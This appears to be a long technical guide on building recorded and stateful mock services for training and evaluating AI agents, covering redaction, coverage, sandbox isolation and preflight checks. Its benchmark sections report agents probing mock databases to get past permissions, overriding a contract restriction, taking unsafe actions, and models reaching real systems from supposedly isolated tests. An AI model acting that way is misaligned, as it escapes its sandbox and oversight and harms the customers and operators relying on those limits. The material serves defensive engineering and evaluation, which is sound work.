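A recording contains whatever passed through the recorder, including any passwords and customer details. If the recorder works at the network or client-library level, the simplest way to protect credentials is never to write them to disk. For example, undici can strip chosen headers from its saved files. Replay then has to ignore those headers when matching requests to recordings, or it will fail. Azure SDK's *Test Proxy Migration* shows such an error, where the new request has a key header that the recording lacks.

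VCR.py can also replace a secret with a placeholder wherever it occurs and restore the real value when it loads the recording. The replacement works on plain text, so it misses a secret that the request encodes differently or that is inside a compressed response. It can also change unrelated text if the secret is very short. Developers should search the finished files for known secrets, because filters have missed some too. Before version 9.4.0, one of VCR.py's filters missed fields in forms of the type used for file uploads and recorded their values.

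Personal data needs a different approach, because the agent reads it. Restoring the real values would show them to the agent, and deleting them would break the episode. For example, an agent might read a charge at step 1 and use its ID to request a refund at step 2. If the developer replaces the ID with "[REMOVED]", the agent has no ID to put in its refund request. If the developer replaces it with one random string in the recorded response and a different one in the recorded refund request, the agent's request won't match the recording.

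The solution is to give each real value its own invented replacement and use it everywhere in the recording, including addresses, message texts and the fields of the match key. When the agent reads an invented ID and sends it back, the request then matches. If two customers shared a replacement, they would merge into one. Replacements should also keep the original format, since a tool may reject an email address without an "@". Amounts, dates and statuses should stay the same unless they identify someone, because the agent's decision depends on them.

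Automatic replacement can miss a name in the middle of a customer's message. In *Agentic Behavior Engineering*, an expert reviews redacted recordings from real use before they enter a test environment. Recordings from a test account with invented customers mostly avoid this problem.

### Coverage

Logs of ordinary use show which calls people and agents make, and with what data, but they are a poor source of failures. If a service returns a particular error once in 1,000 calls, a log of 500 calls has a 61% chance of containing no examples. A developer would need about 3,000 calls for a 95% chance of at least one. Some recorders make this worse by dropping failed runs. VCR.py, for example, has an option to save a recording only if the test finishes without an error.

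Harmful actions are also missing because they are stopped before they reach the service. When a careful employee decides not to refund $500, or an approval step blocks the request, the log contains no response. A supervised recording has the same gap, because the supervisor stops the agent before it makes the mistake. The recording therefore has the least data on consequential actions, whose results the developer most needs to know.

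A developer or a program can fill some gaps by calling the tools with many different arguments, as *Firefly* did with live tool servers. *GroupTravelBench* (2026), a benchmark for planning group trips, collected responses extensively in advance but still had misses because agents wrote the same argument in slightly different ways. It stores each missed call in a separate file so that researchers can later send it to the real service. For a stateful service, the developer would first have to repeat the earlier writes in a test account.

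Exploration can still miss errors that depend on a particular state, so the developer has to script those. For refunds, the scripts would cover an amount above the remaining balance, a charge with an open dispute, an expired password, a dropped connection and a refund that fails later. The provider's list of error codes is a good starting point. A developer can find the common calls in ordinary logs, then write at least one error case for every call that changes state.

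### When to record again

A recording stays the same while the service changes. An agent that trains on old responses may learn to rely on a field that no longer exists, or may never encounter a new confirmation step. Replay cannot reveal these changes because it doesn't contact the service.

The developer should record again when the provider releases a new version of its interface, when a tool's arguments change, or when the result of a live test differs from the recording. OGX also recommends re-recording when the response format changes between versions. Because some changes come without notice, it helps to run the recording script on a schedule and compare the results with the old files. Llama Stack makes this comparison easier by giving response IDs and timestamps fixed values, so most remaining differences are real. An agent environment should replace these values only in a copy used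 for the comparison, since an agent may need the real dates.

If a provider has only moved its interface to a new address, the developer can keep the old recordings and have VCR.py rewrite the address as it loads them. The responses are still old, so the developer should first check a few against the new version.

For stateful services, the developer should re-record the whole episode, because later responses can depend on earlier ones. For example, a new refund at step 2 has a new ID, which the old response at step 3 doesn't contain. The match key also affects which old responses a new recording overwrites. Since version 8.4.0, VCR.py's mode for re-recording everything deletes each old response that matches a new request. If the key leaves out the request body, recording a rejected $90 refund would delete the recording of the successful $30 one.

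## Building a mock that keeps state

The code for a stateful refund mock is short. Checking that its rules match those of the real service takes more work.

### The parts of a mock

The data schema defines what the mock stores. A refund mock needs five tables.

| Table | Contents | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Charges | ID, customer, amount | What the customer paid |
| Refunds | ID, charge, amount, status | What the agent has refunded |
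| Saved responses | Idempotency key, request, response, time | Recognizing retries |
| Events | Refund, due time, outcome | Changes that happen after the call |
| Clock | Current time in the episode | Deciding which events are due |

The charges table has no refund total. The mock adds up the refunds whenever it needs the total, so the two cannot disagree.

Each endpoint, or operation the service offers, has a handler, which is a function that checks the request, reads or changes the database, and builds the response. The refund mock needs handlers for reading a charge, creating a refund and reading a refund. The handlers also contain the business rules, such as the limit on refunds.

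Error codes need the same care as successful responses, because an agent often chooses its next action based on the error. "Charge not found" is a reason to check the ID, "amount exceeds the balance" is a reason to look for earlier refunds, and a server error is a reason to retry. If the mock returns the same general error in all three cases, the agent cannot practice telling them apart.

A snapshot is a copy of the database that the developer restores before each episode. SQLite keeps the whole database in one file, so taking a snapshot can be as simple as copying that file. The snapshot has to include the clock, the saved responses and the undelivered events. Otherwise, a refund notification from one episode could arrive in the next, or a reused key could return a refund that no longer exists. *WEFT* starts each session from a copy-on-write clone, which shares unchanged data with the original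 and stores only the changes. It also saves snapshots during an episode, so several attempts can continue from the same point without repeating the earlier calls.

### The refund handler

The pseudocode below follows the Stripe rules for idempotency keys described earlier. Refunds start as pending and succeed or fail later.

```
function create_refund(request):
    key  = request.idempotency_key
    body = request.body

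    begin transaction                  // one request at a time

    saved = saved_responses.find(key)
    if saved exists and is less than 24 hours old:
        if saved.body != body:
            return error 400 "key_reused"
        return saved.response

    charge = charges.find(body.charge)

    if charge does not exist:
        response = error 404 "charge_not_found"
    else if body.amount <= 0:
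        response = error 400 "invalid_amount"
    else if body.amount > refundable(charge):
        response = error 400 "exceeds_refundable_balance"
    else:
        refund = refunds.insert(charge.id, body.amount, "pending")
        events.insert(refund.id, clock.now + delay, planned_outcome)
        response = 200 with a copy of refund

    if the request has a key:
        saved_responses.put(key, body, response, clock.now)
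    commit
    return response

function refundable(charge):
    active = refunds of this charge whose status is not "failed"
    return charge.amount - total amount of active

function advance_clock(new_time):
    clock.now = new_time
    for each undelivered event that is due, earliest first:
        refund = refunds.find(event.refund)
        refund.status = event.outcome  // "succeeded" or "failed"
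        mark event as delivered
        send a notification with a copy of refund
```

The following sequence starts with an $80 charge and no refunds.

| Step | Response | Refundable balance afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Refund $30 with key A | Pending | $50 |
| Repeat the same request with key A | The saved response | $50 |
| Refund $50 with key A | Error: key reused | $50 |
| Refund $30 with key B | Pending | $20 |
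| Refund $30 with key C | Error: exceeds the balance | $20 |
| The first refund fails | Notification: failed | $50 |
| Repeat the first request with key A | The saved response, "pending" | $50 |

An agent that retries a dropped call with a new key, as in the request with key B, pays the customer twice. The mock allows this, as the real service would. The last step can also mislead an agent, because the saved response still shows "pending" although the refund has failed. The agent has to read the refund itself to learn its status.

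The handler also saves rejected requests. If the agent repeats the request with key C after the first refund has failed, it gets the old error even though the balance is now large enough. Providers may differ here, so the developer should try this in test mode before writing the rule.

The developer decides when the clock moves. It could advance by a minute with every tool call, or jump ahead by a day after the agent tells the customer the money is on its way. The starting data includes the refund's planned outcome, so the developer can choose which episodes contain a failed refund.

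### Different starting data in one mock

Once the handlers work, the developer can create new situations by changing only the data. Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) call this state injection in *CUA-GYM*. They built 94 mock web applications to train agents that operate software through its screen. All the applications have the same commands to inspect, inject and reset a single session's data. The mail application, for example, can start with an empty inbox, several unanswered messages about a project deadline, or a large backlog. The messages, labels and unread counts differ in each case, and so do the tasks an agent can do.

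Each change applies only to the session that made it, so many episodes can share one running application. The mocks and 16 desktop programs together support 32,112 training tasks, or about 290 per application.

For the refund mock, the customer's request for $30 can stay the same while the starting data changes the correct action.

| Starting data | Correct action |
|---|---|
| $80 charge, no refunds | Refund $30 |
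| $80 charge, $60 already refunded | Don't refund $30, because only $20 remains |
| $80 charge, $30 refund pending | Tell the customer that a refund is on its way |
| Two customers with the same name | Find out which one is asking |

Injected data can describe a situation that the handlers would never produce, such as an $80 charge with $100 refunded. *StateForge* (Fei, Xin and colleagues, 2026) therefore loads starting data through a function that rejects missing tables, invalid types and references to objects that don't exist. The refund mock should also check its business rules when it loads data. The data must also agree with whatever the agent has already read or heard.

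The developer should keep the control interface and the database file out of the agent's reach, since an agent that can edit the data can appear to complete a task without doing it. In *ClawsBench*, some agents found the addresses of the mock services and tried to open the databases directly, first with a command-line program and then with Python. File permissions and a restricted user account stopped every attempt in 7,224 runs.

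### Checking a mock against real accounts

*ClawsBench*, published in April 2026, is a useful example because its developers compared their mocks with the real services and counted what they found. It mocks Gmail, Google Calendar, Google Docs, Google Drive and Slack. Each mock is a separate program with its own SQLite database, and together they have 198 routes, which are addresses that each accept a particular type of request.

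The developers followed the same process for each service. A script sent requests to a real account and saved the results, producing 169 fixtures. The developers compared the mock's responses with the fixtures, including field names, value types, the format of empty lists and the side effects of writes. They wrote 328 automated conformance tests and kept a file that tracked which endpoints had an implementation, a fixture and a test. One command runs the whole process. They captured or refreshed all fixtures between March 19 and March 27, 2026, within two weeks of the evaluation, so the services had little time to change.

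| Service | Methods implemented | Fixtures | Conformance tests | Documented quirks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gmail | 62 of 67 | 33 | 39 | 12 |
| Calendar | 38 of 38 | 31 | 24 | 13 |
| Docs | 3 of 3 | 6 | 15 | 16 |
| Drive | 41 of 57 | 42 | 89 | 9 |
| Slack | 45 of 83 | 57 | 161 | 15 |
| Total | 189 of 248 | 169 | 328 | 65 |

The remaining nine routes are additions to the Docs mock that make it easier for agents to use. The 65 quirks are surprising behaviors of the real services, which the developers recorded in a log for each service.

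Coverage is uneven. The Slack mock lacks 38 of the 83 methods, so an agent that calls one of them gets an error where the real service would have carried out the request. If that request would have done harm, the benchmark cannot detect that it would have succeeded. Gmail has 33 fixtures for 62 implemented methods, so at least 29 of those methods have no fixture.

The mocks also share no data with one another. Real services are often linked, as when a calendar invitation triggers an email. If a task depends on such a link, the developer has to program it. *ClawsBench* also lists rate limits, delays and simultaneous access among the things its mocks leave out.

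### Which bugs change an agent's decision

The comparison with the fixtures revealed 11 recurring classes of bug, all of which the developers fixed before the evaluation. *ClawsBench* could not confirm that simpler mocks would have changed the agents' scores, so the last column below is a judgment about how each bug would affect an agent.

| Bug class, most frequent first | What the mock does wrong | Could it change a decision? |
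|---|---|---|
| Overly full write responses | Returns the whole object after a write, where the service returns a few fields | Yes |
| Null or absent | Returns an empty field that the service omits | Rarely |
| Format-dependent fields | Ignores how the requested format changes the response | Sometimes |
| Empty lists | Formats them differently | Rarely, but it can crash a script |
| Default values | Returns fields that the service leaves out | Rarely |
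| Overly detailed lists | Returns full details of every item | Yes |
| Fields that depend on the subtype | Returns the same fields for system labels and user labels, for example | Rarely |
| Missing default objects | Lacks objects that every real account has | Sometimes |
| Wrong nesting | Puts fields at the wrong level or omits inner ones | Rarely, but it can crash a script |
| Wrong side effects of writes | Changes the wrong data | Yes |
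| Fixed values for computed fields | Returns a stored number that the service would calculate | Yes |

Wrong side effects are the most serious, because the agent learns false consequences from them. Suppose a real service cancels a customer's subscriptions when someone deletes the customer's record, but the mock removes only the name and address. An agent that deletes a duplicate record does no damage in the mock, and the scoring program detects no error. The same action on the real service would end subscriptions that the customer is still using. Wrong side effects are the second least common class in the list, so a developer who fixes only the most common differences could easily miss them.

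A mock that returns fixed values can cause a double refund. If it still reports "$0 refunded" after a $30 refund, an agent that checks the charge after a dropped connection will conclude that the refund failed and send it again. The agent is then penalized for a sensible decision.

Responses with too much detail cause a less obvious problem. If the mock's email list includes the full text of each message, the agent can decide which ones to delete without opening any. The real service might return only IDs, and an agent that has learned to delete straight from the list would then delete messages it has not read. Similarly, if the mock returns too much detail after a write, the agent doesn't need to read the object again to confirm the change.

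### What agents did in ClawsBench

*ClawsBench* has 44 tasks, of which 24 test safety. In the safety tasks, the agent could, for example, forward confidential data, delete protected emails or give outsiders access to files. A program scores each run by comparing the database before and after it. A harmful action earns a negative score, down to −1; doing nothing earns 0; and completing the task without a violation earns up to 1. The unsafe action rate is the share of safety runs with a score below zero. Safe completion requires a score of at least 0.8.

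The table shows results for six models running in OpenClaw, an agent framework, with added instructions for using each service and a set of general safety and work rules.

| Model | Success on ordinary tasks | Unsafe action rate | Safe completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 63% | 23% | 50% |
| GLM-5 | 60% | 23% | 48% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 58% | 10% | 48% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 56% | 13% | 48% |
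| GPT-5.4 | 53% | 7% | 41% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 39% | 23% | 26% |

Newer models have since replaced these. With all the instructions, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite in Google's own agent program had the highest unsafe action rate, at 33%. Without the instructions, the OpenClaw agents took unsafe actions in at most 4% of safety runs, mostly because they could barely use the services.

More capable models were not consistently safer, but the exact ranking is uncertain because there are only 24 safety tasks. The 95% confidence interval is 8% to 40% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 0% to 15% for GPT-5.4, and no difference between models was statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. The developers also designed the tasks to provoke violations, so the rates don't estimate how often agents do harm in ordinary office work.

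A mock that keeps state lets the scoring program check what an agent changed without relying on the agent's own account. In one task, a legal review document told the agent not to amend any contracts until the clients had been notified. Agents amended them anyway in 0% to 67% of runs, depending on the model and the agent program. Claude Sonnet 4.6, running in Claude Code, noticed the restriction but dismissed it as a planted instruction and changed all five contracts. The changes were still in the database afterwards, where the scoring program could check them.

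*ClawsBench* reports that its mock's interface displayed a warning that authentication was disabled, and that GPT-5.4 in OpenClaw refused to continue in 39 runs after reading it. The paper attributes part of the model's low unsafe action rate to such refusals. The real services would not show that warning, so a developer should search a mock's responses for any text that appears only in the mock.

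### Checks of shape and checks of behavior

A shape check tests whether a response has the right fields and types, while a behavior check tests whether a call has the right effect on later responses. A mock can pass every shape check and still get a refund's effect on later responses wrong.

A faulty mock can save each refund and return a correctly formatted response, yet ignore idempotency keys and accept refunds of any amount. It can also keep returning a refund total of $0 because no handler updates it.

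| Check | Type | Faulty mock |
|---|---|---|
| The refund response has the same fields and types as the fixture | Shape | Pass |
| The charge has the same fields and types as the fixture | Shape | Pass |
| A request for an unknown charge returns an error in the right format | Shape | Pass |
| After a $30 refund, the charge shows $30 refunded | Behavior | Fail: $0 |
| A retry with the same key creates no second refund | Behavior | Fail: two refunds |
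| A $90 refund of an $80 charge returns an error | Behavior | Fail: accepted |

*ClawsBench* describes its 328 conformance tests as shape comparisons, so this mock would probably pass tests of that kind. In a separate comparison with the fixtures, the developers also checked the side effects of writes and found bugs in them, but they could only check the writes in the fixtures.

The most direct way to check the mock's behavior is to send the same sequence of requests to the mock and to the provider's test mode, then compare the responses after replacing IDs and dates. Each sequence should include a read after every write, and some should include requests that the service rejects. The seven steps in the table for the refund handler would make a good first test.

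A developer can also run thousands of random sequences of requests on the mock alone and check rules that should always hold. In the refund mock, the refunds that have not failed must never add up to more than the charge. A read must not change the database, and a repeated key must not create a second refund. These tests take little compute and find mistakes in unusual sequences. Because the developer writes the rules, only the real service or its test mode can reveal that the developer has misunderstood the service.

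### Mocks written by language models

Language models now write complete mocks, including the data, the handlers and the tests. Four projects from 2026 did this at scale to train agents. Most of their environments are plausible versions of a type of service, such as an online shop, rather than exact copies of a particular provider.

| Source | Scale | Starting point | How it checks state changes |
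|---|---|---|---|
| Wang, Xu and colleagues | 1,000 environments, 35,062 tools | Names of popular websites | Runs the code, then compares the database before and after each task |
| *WEFT* | 8,172 tool servers, 64,755 tools | Public tool documentation and business requirements | Compares each update with the database and with later reads |
| Zhou and colleagues | 422 environments, 4,438 tools | Existing tool definitions | Runs unit tests and replays reference sequences |
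| Fei and colleagues | 544 environments, about 27,700 tools | Collected examples of tasks | Compares each call with its declared effects |

*Infinity Synthetic Environments for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) presents Agent World Model, a system in which a language model generates ten tasks for a service, designs a SQLite database to support them, fills it with data and then writes the tools. The average environment has 35 tools and almost 2,000 lines of code. When a part fails to run, the system returns the error message to the model, which tries again up to five times. The databases, sample data and tool code worked on the first attempt about 87% to 88% of the time, and the whole process cost about 57 cents per environment.

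These environments can have bugs even when their code runs. When two language models reviewed 100 of them, one found bugs in 74% and the other in 83%. They judged 11.5% to 14% of the tasks impossible to complete because of a bug. A manual inspection attributed 44% of the bugs to unusual inputs that the code didn't handle, and 14% to operations that broke the database's constraints. Only about 4% of training runs ended in an environment error, but that figure would not include runs in which a mock accepted an invalid request and reported success.

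The tasks are invented before the tools, and the model writes only the tools they require, so these environments may lack harmful actions that no task needs. Wang, Xu and colleagues also leave out logins and access control, so an agent cannot practice recognizing the limits of its permissions. A developer who wants to train an agent on consequential states should add the harmful actions, and the rules that restrict them, to the specification before the model writes any code.

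*WEFT* adds a written contract between the database design and the code. The contract states which data each tool reads, which data it changes and what it returns. The system tests normal and extreme inputs, then sends each type of error to the part that caused it. For example, a mistake in the database structure leads to a new schema, while a mismatch between a tool's arguments and the data leads to a new contract.

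*WEFT* continues these repairs after agents begin using the environments. A language model reviews failed runs and decides whether the agent, the mock, the task or the scoring program was at fault. Three rounds of repair reduced the share of tool calls that returned errors from 1.76% to 0.96% in the runs selected for training. Training a model on the repaired version instead of the unrepaired one, with the same tasks and number of runs, raised its scores on three benchmarks by 3.65 to 5.25 percentage points. A lower error rate alone is weak evidence of a better mock, since removing the limit on refunds would also lower it.

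The scoring programs needed stricter selection. For reinforcement learning, *WEFT* ran each of 5,000 candidate tasks 16 times and kept the 1,954 (39%) where the program's scores agreed well enough with a language model's separate assessment.

In *ToolVerse*, Zhou, Yue and colleagues (2026) store each mock's data in Python dictionaries, which map names to values. They keep a set of tools only if it passes every unit test. They then run a reference sequence of calls for each task to confirm that the task still works as the data changes, and discard any task that a test agent cannot solve in eight attempts. Dictionaries are easy to write and copy, but they don't enforce relationships between records. A database with the right constraints would reject a refund for a charge that doesn't exist, but a dictionary would store it unless the handler checked for the charge.

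Fei and colleagues have the most explicit rules for state changes. Each tool declares whether it reads or writes, which data it may change and when it must fail. Automated tests then check that reads leave the data unchanged, that writes stay within their declared limits, and that a call whose conditions are not met, such as canceling an order that has already shipped, returns a clear error. The system tries to repair environments that fail and discards those it cannot fix.

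They use the same comparison of data to score agents. A reference run of the task produces a list of required changes, and the agent's score is

*R* = *M* / (*N* + *U*)

where *N* is the number of required changes, *M* is how many of them the agent made correctly, and *U* is the weighted number of changes it should not have made. The score does not depend on the order of the calls, so an agent can solve the task in a different way from the reference run.

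This formula is lenient toward harmful extra actions. Suppose the data contains only refund totals, and the agent issues the correct $30 refund but also refunds another customer by mistake. Then *M*, *N* and *U* are all 1, and the score is 0.5. An agent that does nothing gets 0, so training would favor issuing both refunds over doing nothing. *ClawsBench* avoids this with negative scores. A developer could also make the reward negative whenever the agent makes any change on a list of serious ones.

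All four projects check their mocks mainly against specifications or tests that a language model wrote. If the model wrongly assumes that a failed refund still counts toward the limit, the handler and its test can contain the same mistake, and the test will pass. Wang, Lu and colleagues had a similar problem with scoring programs in *CUA-GYM*. When one agent handled both the solution and the scoring, the scoring program tended to check how the agent had built the solution instead of whether the task was complete, so they gave the scoring to a second agent that could see the task and the resulting data but not the first agent's code.

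The same separation would help with a refund mock. One model can write the handlers, and another can write the tests from the provider's documentation without seeing the handlers. The developer first runs the tests against the provider's test mode. A test that fails there contains a wrong assumption about the service, and the developer should correct the test before running it against the mock.

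## Keeping calls away from the live service

A call that bypasses the mock and reaches the live service is hard to notice. A good refund mock returns the same "Refund accepted" message as the real payment service, so the agent's transcript looks the same whether or not money moved.

### How a mocked call becomes real

Many mocks and recorders run inside the agent's program and intercept requests by modifying its client libraries. If they miss a client, its requests go to the live service. Moto, the AWS emulator, can miss a client created before Moto starts. It intercepts requests through an event handler, and Amazon's Python library gives each new client the handlers that exist at that moment. A tool can easily run into this problem if it creates its client when the program imports its code. Moto's documentation recommends importing that code after Moto starts or patching the existing client.

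Recorders can also contact the live service by design, to get real responses that fill gaps in a recording. The table combines the modes in VCR.py's *Usage* with those of undici.

| Recorder and mode | The recording lacks the call | The recording file is missing |
|---|---|---|
| VCR.py, "once" (default) | Error | Live call |
| VCR.py, "new_episodes" | Live call | Live call |
| VCR.py, "none" | Error | Error |
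| undici, "record" (default) | Live call | Live call |
| undici, "update" | Live call | Live call |
| undici, "playback" | Error | Error |

In VCR.py's default mode, a misspelled file name can cause a real refund, because the recorder finds no recording and calls the live service to make a new one. undici's default mode sends every request to the real service, even if a recording exists. Requests to addresses on undici's exclusion list also go to the real network.

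VCR.py's "none" mode blocks only the new requests that the recorder intercepts, although the documentation recommends it for dangerous requests and says that it "guarantees that no new HTTP requests will be made". Besides the proxy bug described earlier, code elsewhere in the program could turn off interception for too long, which let requests reach the live service even when the recording was write-protected. Version 9.4.0 fixed this second leak. Until version 9.3.2, the "new_episodes" mode also opened a real connection for every encrypted request it replayed, although the response came from the recording.

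A call that accidentally reaches the live service does more damage if it carries a valid production key. Programs often read their keys from environment variables, which they inherit from the process that started them. An agent launched from a developer's terminal can therefore have the developer's live payment key without anyone deliberately providing it.

Some test modes send real notifications by design. Paddle (2024), a payment provider, sends customer emails from its sandbox. Developers sometimes entered made-up addresses, which could belong to real people. Since March 2024, Paddle has sent these emails only to addresses at the domain the developer registered with, and it forwards the others to the account's main address. According to AWS's *Request production access (Moving out of the Amazon SES sandbox)*, Amazon's email sandbox can send up to 200 messages a day to addresses and domains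 the developer has verified. If the developer has verified the company's domain, an agent could email anyone at the company.

### NovaFabric's mocked replay

NovaFabric records agents' runs as evidence for audits and can rerun them in a "mocked" mode. In *NovaFabric*, Seyedkazemi Ardebili (2026) reports replaying ten recorded runs in this mode. In each recorded run, agents had used web requests, command-line programs and other tools to decide whether a piece of software was ready for release. None of the replays made a live call to a model, but only two finished within the five-minute limit. The other eight got stuck on network steps, such as remote logins over SSH.

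The replay was using stored responses for the model but not for the tools. NovaFabric had code for replacing tool responses, which had passed its unit tests, but the replay never used it. To confirm the cause, Seyedkazemi Ardebili replayed a recording with one model call and one SSH-like tool call, both with stored responses. The program received the stored model response, then tried to open a real connection to the recorded host and timed out.

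A replay of this kind can repeat the original actions, because the stored model responses lead the program to make the same tool calls. In the refund example, the program would request the $30 refund a second time, and if that request had a new idempotency key, the customer would receive the money twice.

An incorrect field in NovaFabric's results hid the problem. The field was supposed to count the tool calls answered from storage, but it contained the number of tool calls in the recording, so every mocked replay reported substitutions that had not happened. Seyedkazemi Ardebili has since fixed it.

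A second report, published in October and also titled *NovaFabric* (Seyedkazemi Ardebili, 2026), describes a stricter version. By default, the replay now stops with an error if a call has no recorded response, if a tool call doesn't match the recording, or if the program leaves a recorded response unused. It also returns stored results for tools that use the Model Context Protocol and, experimentally, for Python tools that the developer has declared to the recorder. When a tool call has no stored result, the replay runs the tool live only if the operator has allowed that type of side effect. Tools labeled as having no side effects don't need this permission, so a call from a mislabeled tool could reach the live service.

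These changes close only part of the gap. The replay can stop only on calls it intercepts, and it intercepts them inside the agent's program. If an undeclared tool opens its own SSH connection, the call never reaches the code that compares calls with the recording. According to the October report, network connections during replay are "reported, not blocked", so a refund could go through before the connection is reported.

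For some types of tool, NovaFabric's ordinary recording settings store only a hash of the result, so a replay cannot return the result to the agent. With an optional permissive setting, the program can continue after a mismatch, and some unsupported model calls go to the real provider. Seyedkazemi Ardebili has not repeated the September experiment with the new version, so it is unknown how many of the ten runs would now finish.

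### Defenses in order

The developer should start with the defense that depends least on knowing what the agent will do. The table shows how three defenses would affect different kinds of escaped call.

| Cause of the escape | No outbound network for the agent | Credentials valid only on the mock | Refusal of unmatched calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| A client that the mock doesn't intercept | Blocks the call | Live service rejects the call | No effect |
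| A recorder that contacts the live service on a miss | Blocks the call | Live service rejects the call | Blocks the call |
| A tool server outside the isolated network | No effect | Live service rejects the call | No effect |
| A test mode that sends real notifications | No effect | No effect | No effect |

The agent, its tools and the mocks can run in containers on a private network with no route to the internet. The following Docker Compose file sets up such a network for the refund example.

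```yaml
services:
  agent:
    image: refund-agent
    networks: [episode]
    environment:
      PAYMENTS_URL: http://payments-mock:8080
      PAYMENTS_KEY: mock-only-7c1e
  payments-mock:
    image: refund-mock
    networks: [episode]
networks:
  episode:
    internal: true
```

The last safeguard is to remove the network route to the live service. A forgotten client or a command-line program in the agent's container then fails to connect, whether or not the mock covers it. The block should reject connections immediately instead of letting them time out, so that a call that gets past the mock isn't mistaken for a slow response.

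The agent still needs to reach its language model. If the model runs elsewhere, the developer can allow connections to its address only. Some model providers also run tools such as web search on their own servers. A local network block cannot stop these tools, so the developer has to turn them off in the request to the model. Any separate tool server needs the same isolation as the agent, because it makes its own connections.

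**The mock should accept one invented key and reject all others.** Then, if a production key is still in the agent's environment, the first call to the mock will fail and reveal the mistake. Moto's documentation recommends setting dummy AWS credentials so that the client library doesn't look for real ones. It also advises against writing keys into the code, because dummy values can't replace them there.

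Starting each episode with no environment variables and adding only those it needs is safer than removing known secrets from a full set. Until version 0.106, NovaFabric's jobs on the cluster schedulers SLURM and LSF could receive every variable in the submitting user's shell, because both schedulers copy the environment by default. The newer version submits jobs from a minimal environment. On a cloud machine, a program may also be able to get credentials from a local service run by the cloud provider. The developer should block that service or give the machine no permissions.

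Credentials matter most when the substitute is a provider's test mode, because the agent must then be able to reach the provider over the network. Stripe uses the same address for test and live requests and tells them apart by the key, so a network rule cannot block only the live ones. An agent with only a test key cannot refund a real charge, because Stripe doesn't make live objects accessible from a sandbox.

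A call that reaches the live service can cause harm even if its credentials are invalid. The service would reject a refund request, for example, but would still receive any customer data in it. Some services, such as public web forms, require no credentials.

During an episode, a recorder should run in a mode that never contacts the live service, such as "none" in VCR.py or "playback" in undici. A mock should return an error for an operation it doesn't support instead of forwarding the request. Developers can choose among several fallback rules for requests that have no match, but none should contact the live service.

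None of the three defenses stops a provider's test mode from sending real email, and a capture server doesn't help if the provider sends the email from its own systems. The developer should therefore check the provider's notification settings and fill the test data with addresses at a domain they control.

Before training or evaluation, the developer should run some episodes with the block in place and count all attempted outbound connections, including blocked ones, because each blocked attempt is a call that the mock should have handled.

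In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that models under evaluation had reached real systems from test environments meant to be isolated. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reviewed 141,006 runs and concluded that checking every internet access path beforehand would have helped reveal the problem sooner.

### What to test before the first episode

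The counter should run outside the agent's program, for example on the firewall. In an early build of NovaFabric, two bugs left the log of network events empty in all ten scenarios, even though the agents were making network calls. After the fixes, the log contained events in all ten. A preflight run using the original log would have counted zero connections and passed.

The developer therefore needs to check that the counter works. A short script in the agent's container can try to connect to a harmless server the developer owns. The connection should fail, and the count should rise by one. If the count stays at zero, a zero count in the other episodes is not evidence that they attempted no outside connections.

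Ordinary episodes may not use the routes through which calls escape, so the preflight run should try them deliberately:

1. Request a refund that the recording doesn't contain.
2. Start the replay with the recording file missing.
3. Create a payment client before the mock starts, then use it to read a charge.
4. Open a connection from a command-line program that the agent can run.
5. Repeat the connection test from every tool server.
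6. Call the mock with a key other than its own and confirm that it returns an error.

The tests should use invented customer data and the mock's key, in case the block fails. The developer should repeat them after adding a tool, updating a client library or changing the container image, since any of these can open a new route to the live service.

### Why a clean run is not enough

Suppose each episode has a probability *p* of making at least one live call. The chance of seeing none in *n* independent episodes is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on *p* is the value at which this chance falls to 5%:

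*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

For 1,000 episodes without a live call, the bound is 0.299%. The third column below shows how many episodes in a million-episode training run would make live calls at that rate.

| Independent episodes with no live call | 95% upper bound on the rate | Expected episodes with live calls, per million |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 259,000 |
| 100 | 3.0% | 29,500 |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 3,000 |
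| 10,000 | 0.030% | 300 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |

These are upper bounds, and the true rate may be zero. But if each live call could refund real money, a test that cannot rule out 3,000 such episodes gives little protection. To bring the bound down to one episode per million, the developer would need three million clean episodes, more than the training run contains.

The episodes also have to be independent, and repeated runs of the same task often aren't. Seyedkazemi Ardebili ran ten scenarios ten times each to measure how completely NovaFabric recorded them. Every repetition of a scenario gave the same value, so the effective sample size was ten instead of 100. Treating the runs as independent would have shrunk the margin of error from 0.064 to 0.017. In a preflight run, if a task's tools determine whether a call escapes, 1,000 episodes built from ten tasks provide only ten independent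 observations, and the upper bound is 26%.

Even a large independent sample describes only the agent that the developer tested. Reinforcement learning changes the agent's behavior, and a later version may try a command or tool that the first version never used. The network block has to work whatever calls the agent makes, so the preflight run should concentrate on testing the block. One deliberate connection attempt through each route tests the block better than another thousand ordinary episodes.

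## Starting an episode in a consequential state

Once no call can reach the live service, the developer can safely start an episode at a point where the agent could take a risky action next. The starting state consists of the data in the mock services and the history the agent can read. *τ²-Bench* (2025), a benchmark of customer-support conversations, likewise defines an episode's state as the databases plus the log of all actions, responses and messages.

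### Three procedures

The simplest method is to seed the mock's data and give the agent a fresh task, as in the refund mock that starts with $60 already refunded. *ClawsBench*'s safety tasks also put the hazard in the starting data. *The Tool Decathlon* (2025), a benchmark of long office and research tasks, gives 67% of its tasks a setup script, a folder of prepared files or both, because people rarely start work with an empty inbox. Calls to the mock's own tools can also create the starting data. According to *UniACE* (2026), the telecom tasks in *τ²-Bench* start with a series of tool calls that set the state. If the tools enforce the service's rules, this method prevents starting data that breaks them.

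The agent starts a seeded episode with no history of its own, so the episode cannot reproduce the moment after a dropped connection, when the agent has requested a refund but has no confirmation that it went through. The agent also has to reach the risky moment by itself, and in some episodes it won't.

Re-executing a recorded prefix supplies that history. The developer loads the data as it was at the start of a recorded run, sends the recorded calls to the mock in order, and lets the agent continue after the last one. *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) does this in a mock retail back office where agents issue refunds, cancel orders, send emails and adjust inventory. Before the agent continues, a program checks that every response matches the recorded one byte for byte. On average, a run had 17 points just before an action the paper classes as irreversible, so one recording can supply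 many starting states. Prefixes can also come from real use, as when OpenAI replays production prefixes.

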